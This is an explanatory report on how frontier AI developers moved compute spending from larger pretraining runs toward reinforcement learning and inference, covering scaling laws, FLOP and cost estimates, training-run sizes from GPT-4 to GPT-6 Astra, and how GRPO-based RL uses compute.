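# The shift of frontier AI spending from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and inference

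## Where the compute goes in building and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and run these models in data centres full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The processing these chips do is called compute. Developers measure it in chip-hours, dollars or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. From about 2020 to 2024, the leading companies improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. From late 2024, they put more of their added compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. They also spent more on longer computation for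 each answer and on capacity to serve customers.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that software uses to process text. The model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word, and predicts the next token. Most of the compute used at every stage depends on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes.

### From experiments to customers

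The largest companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest case comes from a smaller one, Reflection. In November 2026 it released Beam as an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) and described how it built the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks, or "experts", and each token passes through eight of them, so only 23.4 billion of the model's 501.3 billion parameters are active for any one token.

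Reflection's engineers began by training a "ladder" of small models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and tried each proposed change on every rung. They measured each change by how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A new classifier for choosing web pages, for instance, did as well as a standard one would have done with 1.35 times the compute. They treated differences under 5 percent as noise. Nobody outside the company uses these small models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a model of similar size from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, explains that the K2 team settles its main decisions on a small scale first because pretraining takes most of the compute. Preparing the data also takes compute. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining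 data were synthetic, meaning that other models generated them.

In pretraining, the chips run batches of text through the model, measure the error of its predictions, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to that error, and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Reflection did this with 23.8 trillion tokens on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. A run that keeps so many chips in step is easily interrupted, and this one had to recover 103 times. The K2 team's largest model had sudden jumps in the loss during training, and 40 times the run went back to a saved copy older than the latest one, discarding the work done since. Pretraining produces a base model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as holding a broad base of information and contextual understanding.

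Many developers now add mid-training, which keeps pretraining's next-token objective but uses more carefully chosen data and much longer documents. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model the same way on worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

In reinforcement learning (RL), some chips generate the model's attempts, called rollouts, while others train the model on them. Beam's main RL run used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks and produced over 100 million rollouts, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating for every chip that trained. The run comes to about 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining.

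Beam's proportions are far from universal. *EngGPT2* (2026) used about 235,000 of some 250,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and only 4,000 for everything after mid-training. At the other extreme, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage and 327 for all its other training, but it started from models that someone else had already pretrained. Developers with similar models choose different splits.

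Once the company releases the model, the chips are used only for inference, which means running the model forward without adjusting its parameters. The cost continues for as long as people use the model. The company also uses inference internally to generate rollouts, write synthetic data and test models.

### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb turn these stages into numbers, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training has to make that forward pass and then a backward pass to work out the adjustments, which costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

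- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, meaning those used to process a given token. The rules leave out attention, the work of comparing tokens with one another. Attention was about 2 percent of the total in Beam's pretraining, but its share grows with the length of the text, so the rules undercount more when a model handles very long documents.

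By the first rule, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 at about 2.1 × 10^25, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The Llama figure is calculated directly from disclosed parameter and token counts. OpenAI disclosed neither for GPT-4, so Epoch estimated its compute from the likely hardware and training time. Where a company reveals almost nothing, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. That method missed by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models of known size, so small differences in estimated compute between closed models mean little.

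Serving the same 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^14 for a thousand-token reply. That is tiny compared with the training run, but the total grows with the number of users. After the model has processed 60 trillion tokens, inference has used as much compute as training did. By these rules, training takes three times as much compute per token as inference for a model of any size, so the two totals are always equal once the model has processed three times the number of training tokens.

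RL uses compute both to generate tokens and to train on them. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which used RL to train small models as sellers, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates and 6 for each token it trains on. If the model trains once on everything it generates, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a quarter of which goes to generation.

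### Why size became the measure

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the compute was well allocated. At that rate, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and each tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent. A developer who wants steady progress from adding compute therefore has to increase spending exponentially.

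The trend held over many orders of magnitude, which made it something a company could plan around. It couldn't hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, since loss can't reach zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the limit into their own formula:

Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data.

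Both papers found that more compute helps, but they recommended different ways to use it. For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute budget to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

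Developers now exceed that ratio on purpose because they take expected inference into account when planning a training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model trained for longer is cheap to run afterwards. The 100-billion-parameter example above has 200 tokens per parameter. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have trained a model of about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens. That model would have had a lower loss but cost three times as much per token served.

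Scaling laws gave companies a reason to measure their ambition by the size of their pretraining runs. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the growth in model size directly to the 2020 scaling-law result, which led developers to expect better performance from larger models. People first compared models by parameter count, but training FLOP made more sense after Chinchilla outperformed larger models. Anyone could also estimate training FLOP from a model's published parameter and token counts. While post-training remained small, pretraining accounted for nearly all the compute in the final training run, so it made little difference whether people meant pretraining compute or the total for the run.

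But these laws relate pretraining compute to errors in predicting text, so they don't describe what a model gains from RL or from thinking longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, were early reasoning models trained with RL to work through problems at length. Epoch AI declined to infer their training compute from benchmark scores, because the extra inference behind each answer might have changed how scores relate to training compute.

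### Utilization, and why dollars and FLOP diverge

Chips run below their advertised speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and they sit idle after failures. Model FLOP utilization is the share of the advertised speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. Beam's pretraining reached 21 percent when running steadily and 18 percent with slow restarts included. In mid-training, the median was 13.7 percent with documents of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent with documents of 512,000. *EngGPT2* reports a similar decline, from 21 percent in pretraining to 14 and 8 percent in the later long-text phases.

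Lost time reduces useful compute further. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining went into steps that the final model kept. The rule of six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that run, while 6,144 chips running at full speed for the same period could have done 2.6 × 10^25. Reflection therefore got about 13 percent of the hardware's theoretical maximum, even though its engineers had worked hard to tune the run.

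RL generally uses chips less efficiently because it requires generating text. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. In the main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81 percent of the time in a typical step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87 percent for the 30-billion-parameter one, far more than the quarter estimated from operation counts. Uneven rollout lengths also slowed generation. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time.

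Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to get from FLOP to money:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

If the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of the worked example run on Nvidia H800 chips, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a price of $2 an hour, the job takes 13.5 million chip-hours and costs $27 million at 25 percent utilization. At 10 percent, the same number of operations takes 34 million chip-hours and costs $67 million. How low utilization falls in RL is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. A company that moves a fixed budget from pretraining to RL will therefore perform fewer FLOP, even though its spending has not fallen.

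### Three quantities that people confuse

The size of the final training run is the compute used to train one released model, including post-training. Most published estimates describe this figure, and it is usually what people mean by the cost of training a model.

A company's yearly research compute is all the compute it uses that year to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data generation, models it never releases, and final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Their share of FLOP was probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

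Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on data centres (chips, buildings and power equipment) at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. This figure is a poor guide to what any one developer is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the investment behind their models appears mostly in the accounts of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Much of the hardware also does other work, such as choosing what appears in social media feeds, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Capital spending also buys equipment that lasts for years, so the stock of chips can keep growing even when spending is flat.

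A company's final training run can shrink while its compute for research and for customers grows. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, and about half of its compute that year went to research, a lower share than in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's computing power quadruples while the share for research falls from two thirds to a half, with the rest serving customers. Compute for research then triples, and compute for customers grows sixfold. If the final training run drops from 10 percent of research compute to 2 percent, that run still shrinks by 40 percent. The dispute over whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 concerns only the final training run, so OpenAI's other uses of compute could have grown rapidly either way.

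## Whether pretraining runs stopped growing

Whether pretraining runs stopped growing depends on which developers and years are counted. The compute used in the largest run by any developer grew about twentyfold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, but the runs behind the best models of the day mostly stayed under three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 probably took several times more compute than any earlier OpenAI model, and GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. In 2026, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run yet, and outside estimates suggest that Anthropic also used much more compute than in its earlier runs.

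Until September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Estimates of compute for the whole final training run were therefore a good guide to pretraining compute. For later reasoning models, the total can be much larger than pretraining compute, so a rising total is weaker evidence that pretraining grew.

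### The estimates

The estimates below up to Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, except the upper figure for GPT-4.5, which was converted into FLOP from Epoch's hardware estimates. The last three rows are based on an inference, an outside guess and a company statement.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely hardware and training time |
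| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10^25 | Epoch's 10th to 90th percentile |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores; cluster size and training time |
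| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Speculation from other Claude models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch's estimate for the whole run |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably below GPT-4.5 | Inference; no figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 10^27 | Outside guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI calls it its largest run |

Training compute grew 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok-3, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds the same average rate for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest run was therefore still on trend when headlines about the end of scaling appeared in late 2024. Growth in the largest known run stalled afterwards, with Grok 4 using hardly more compute than Grok-3 and spending part of it on reinforcement learning. In mid-2026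 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, whereas with fivefold yearly growth from Grok-3 the largest run would have exceeded 4 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Larger runs may exist, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little for a direct calculation of their training compute. Epoch AI counts Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP and projected that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

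Training compute for the best models stayed closer to flat, at least from 2023 to mid-2025. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as examples. The models trained with the most compute weren't usually the best. Grok 4, for instance, was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Claude Opus 4 may be an exception to the flat trend, since Epoch speculatively estimates that it used about 2.4 to 9.5 times GPT-4's training compute.

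It is also hard to say which model is best at a given moment. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores models on a general capability index. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, released within a week of each other in December 2025, scored 152.0 and 152.9, each with an uncertainty range about seven or eight points wide. If their training runs were very different sizes, the run size recorded for "the best model" would depend on which of the two was chosen.

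### From the plateau reports to GPT-5

In late 2024, news reports said AI companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs to justify the cost. That December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as we know it would end. He argued that chips and clusters keep improving, but there is only one internet to train on. His forecast left open how much further developers could get with existing data.

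GPT-4.5 then seemed to confirm the reports. OpenAI could not get enough chips in one place to train it. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on why the company had to use several clusters while "aiming for another 10x jump". OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. Many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

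The size of the run is uncertain by a factor of about five. Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP comes from benchmark scores, a method that underestimates compute for models that score poorly for their size and is therefore likely to be wrong here. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch used satellite images and other evidence about the cluster to estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 25 percent utilization, that hardware would perform between 8 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of the hardware range gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's compute, which agrees with Tootoonchian's remark if the jump was in raw compute.

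OpenAI has published no compute figure for GPT-5. It had raised training compute roughly a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered GPT, and the same increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Epoch AI argues that the actual run was smaller than even GPT-4.5's, because from about September 2024 reasoning techniques made it worthwhile to use much more compute on post-training. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

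In Epoch's illustrative example, a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training methods. With the new methods, it could produce an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. The tenfold reduction in pretraining spending is also rough, because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

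The illustration shows how a model trained with less compute could match GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or train a smaller model until its total training compute was just as high. Epoch thinks the methods were too new. A developer has to test each change to the post-training recipe, which takes more time and more chips on a larger model, and also has to design tasks and collect data. OpenAI had little time for this, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. So, in Epoch's view, OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as time, data and experiment compute allowed. This saved compute only on the final run, and Epoch thinks the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than that of GPT-4.5.

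The research firm SemiAnalysis offers some independent support for this account. It believes o1, o3 and GPT-5 all rest on base models from the GPT-4o era, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-5's pretraining took roughly 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI would then have needed at least three times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining to reach a total of 2 × 10^26. That is possible but unlikely for a company still working out how to scale the method, so Epoch's "probably" seems justified.

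### The larger runs of 2026

Epoch expected the fall to be temporary. Post-training had been cheap to expand because it started so small, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pretraining, it would catch up in eight months at that rate, and each further tripling would then be expensive. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly. In September 2025 Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said shortages of pretraining data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prove the forecast wrong.

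The forecast was right about the direction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and told reporters that the model came from its largest training run ever, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run used more than 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on that many chips but declined to discuss the model's internal details.

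These statements could describe a run that grew mainly through reinforcement learning. But Lü (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in making the model sound impressive. Still, the claim to have trained its largest model yet is specific, and several executives made matching statements.

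OpenAI did not disclose how much compute the run used, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, about two and a half times as many as an H100. At 25 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 9 × 10^26 in 165 days. These totals could double with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. If the run lasted about as long as GPT-4.5's, it plausibly used between 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

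That would make Astra's run several times larger than the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. It would also be about the size the old pattern predicted for GPT-5, but OpenAI would have reached it a year later and one version number higher. If runs had grown fivefold each year from GPT-4.5's middle estimate, they would have reached about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, just above the top of the range. OpenAI's runs are growing again, but there is no good evidence that they have caught up with the earlier trend.

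Larger runs probably returned at other companies before Astra. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, dates the first notably larger flagship models since GPT-4 to late 2025, and says they were likely Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates that training compute has grown 10 to 25 times since GPT-4, to about 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is speculation based on the chips companies had available and on how their models behaved and were priced, and neither company gave a compute figure.

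The guesses for spring 2026 are higher. In *My picture of the present in AI*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP each. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, replied that this was reasonable. He estimated that each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and assumed it used 300 megawatts for one run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set of chips can do about 4 × 10^20 eight-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

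This calculation estimates how much compute the companies' chips could have supplied, without evidence of how much the companies used. It also assumes high utilization. At the 21 percent that Reflection's engineers reached in Beam's pretraining, the same chips would do about 7 × 10^26. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* later gave 1.3 × 10^27 for "probably" Mythos 5 and "possibly" GPT-5.5, but that matches the earlier figure, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. An estimate on the order of 10^27 is reasonable for these models, but a more precise one would be guesswork.

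A model can improve for reasons other than a larger pretraining run. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) argues that Mythos's jump in hacking ability more likely came from reinforcement learning aimed directly at cyberattack and defence, although the model's presentation encouraged readers to credit a new era of pretraining. The author calls this a suspicion and has no inside information. The argument is compatible with Greenblatt's guess, since Anthropic could have enlarged both stages at once, but it means Mythos's abilities are poor evidence of the size of its pretraining run.

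There are also rumours of a still larger OpenAI run. According to Wallstreetcn, SemiAnalysis wrote in a July 2026 memo that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model code-named Doug. An anonymous account on X said Doug was separate from GPT-6. OpenAI's purchases are at least consistent with a larger run, since Huang said that 400,000 more GPUs would follow the ones used for Astra.

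### Why the growth paused

A good explanation has to account for why developers other than xAI stayed well below 10^27 FLOP through most of 2025. It also has to account for why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though it already had the hardware for a run of GPT-4.5's size.

Returns to pretraining have always diminished. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 11 percent, so GPT-4.5's modest improvement is roughly what the law predicts. The disappointment with GPT-4.5 did show that customers may not value a small drop in loss enough to pay ten times the price. The larger runs of 2026 are evidence against the claim that pretraining was no longer worthwhile at all, because companies would hardly have used so many chips without expecting a gain. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer,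 similarly wrote during the pause, in a post that Transformer quotes, that pretraining wasn't dead but was "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

The amount of text needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP illustrates Sutskever's argument that data is scarce. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found for Chinchilla, the run would train a model of 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens. Nesov thinks that around 120 tokens per active parameter is closer to the best ratio for a modern mixture-of-experts model. At that ratio, the run would train 1.2 trillion active parameters on about 140 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Reflection used for Beam.

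Nesov expects there to be enough data for the models of 2026, but a shortage from 2027. Nesov projects that a leading run in 2028 would need 4.5 times more unique data than exists, and one in 2031 about 15 times more. Developers could fill part of the gap by training on the same text up to four or five times. These projections are one person's extrapolations, and they depend on how much text, code and video the companies hold privately, which outsiders don't know. Epoch points out that synthetic data also makes compute harder to count, because when a company uses a large model to write training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small model's total. Data scarcity may well limit the next few rounds of growth, but it explains the pause of 2025 less well, since developers apparently found enough data for larger runs within a year.

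Large models are expensive to serve because they need a lot of fast memory, and customers see this in GPT-4.5's price. To produce text quickly, a company keeps all of a model's parameters in the fast memory of one group of closely connected chips, along with the intermediate results for every conversation in progress. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of this memory, while a rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has about 14. If parameters take up half the memory and each needs one byte, the server can hold a model of about 320 billion parameters and the rack can hold one of about 7 trillion.

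A model too large for its group of chips still runs, but more slowly and at a higher cost per token. Nesov gives a hypothetical case in which a model twice the size costs three times as much to serve. Slow generation also delays reinforcement learning. By Nesov's account, OpenAI kept its main models small for these reasons until the new racks arrived in large numbers. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he expects serving hardware to keep limiting the size of OpenAI's flagship models.

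Other commenters on Greenblatt's post disputed this. One cited Epoch AI's estimate that by the third quarter of 2025 Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier, had more computing power in the newer Blackwell chips than in the H100's generation, at a ratio of 5 to 4. If so, OpenAI did not have to design GPT-5 around the old servers. Epoch AI raises a different objection, that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on its outputs. Serving costs therefore don't fully explain why a company would avoid training a large model, though they are a good reason to sell small ones.

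The wait for new clusters explains well why almost nobody attempted a 10^27 FLOP training run in 2025. Josh You estimated for the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that such a run would need at least 200,000, and likely more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had customers to serve and experiments to run. Only xAI's Colossus was thought large enough to hold the whole run at one site. Keeping up the old pace of hundredfold growth every two years would have required capacity to grow tenfold each year.

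The timing of the new data centres also fits the return of large runs. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could in December 2025 have done about 70 GPT-4-sized runs, or roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. OpenAI's Texas site followed, and in March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what might be "the best model in the world" there (*GPT-6*). You's forecast was that no new run of 10^27 FLOP would happen before 2027. If the guesses about Mythos or the upper estimates for Astra are right, one happened sooner.

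A chip shortage cannot explain why GPT-5's pretraining run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had more hardware a few months after training GPT-4.5, so it could have repeated a run of that size.

**Better returns outside pretraining** are the only explanation that accounts directly for the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When post-training is 1 percent of the budget, tripling it adds 2 percent to the cost, while tripling pretraining adds nearly 200 percent. If both improve the model about equally, as Epoch believes they did at first, a company should spend its next dollar on post-training, even if pretraining still works as well as ever. Experiments also competed for the same chips. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run.

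The same reasoning implies that pretraining becomes attractive again once post-training is no longer cheap, and Epoch used it to predict the reversal a year before Astra. The successful forecast supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's new clusters opened during that year, so a company that had only been waiting for chips would also have started a larger run around then.

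## How reinforcement learning uses compute and what it buys

From late 2024, companies expanded post-training mainly by using RL on tasks whose results software can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published one of the first detailed accounts of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a later version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that September.

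### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek's engineers began with the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. To make an experimental model called R1-Zero, they skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to RL, because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find. They repeated four steps:

1. The model generates 16 rollouts for the same question. Each contains written reasoning followed by an answer.
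2. A program scores every rollout. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. A separate reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.
3. The training software works out each rollout's advantage, which depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

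This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If a group of G rollouts earns the rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model makes four rollouts and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct rollout would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

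The software then changes the parameters to increase the average of this expression over the group:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

The ratio ρ_i is the rollout's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. It starts at 1 and rises as training makes the rollout more likely. The clip function limits how much a single update can gain from this increase. With ε at 0.2, for example, the correct rollout above can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising its probability by more than 20 percent adds no further gain. DeepSeek used a much looser limit for R1, with ε at 10, because tight limits kept many tokens from contributing to training. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. GRPO needs less compute than the older method it replaced, partly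 because it uses the group average instead of a second model that predicts scores.

R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which makes 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model also began to write longer reasoning, check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Its scores jumped at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens.

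R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples and then ran RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Another round of fine-tuning and a second RL stage followed. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of answers to general questions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The maths ability came almost entirely from RL on top of the base model, while the other stages made the model more useful.

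### Generating, grading and waiting

RL uses much of its compute for inference because the model has to produce its own training data. Generating text one token at a time also uses chips inefficiently. In Beam's main RL run, about four or five chips generated text for every one that trained the model.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, breaks down the cost of RL. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of two models, which has 42 billion active parameters. Rollouts took 43.8 percent of the cost, training 43.5 percent and grading 12.7 percent. Tests can show only whether a program works, so Xiaomi used extra inference for graders that also compared the solutions in a group and favoured those that solved the problem well and with fewer tokens. Rollouts and grading, which are both inference, together took about 56 percent of the cost, a smaller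 majority than the chip counts for Beam would suggest.

Waiting for the longest rollouts takes even more time with agents, which work through many steps with tools. Each training step for MiMo-V2.6 used about 25,000 rollouts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Xiaomi reduced the waiting by interrupting unfinished rollouts once it had enough finished ones for a batch, then resuming them later. But the model's parameters had changed in the meantime, so the chips had to process the earlier part of each interrupted rollout again.

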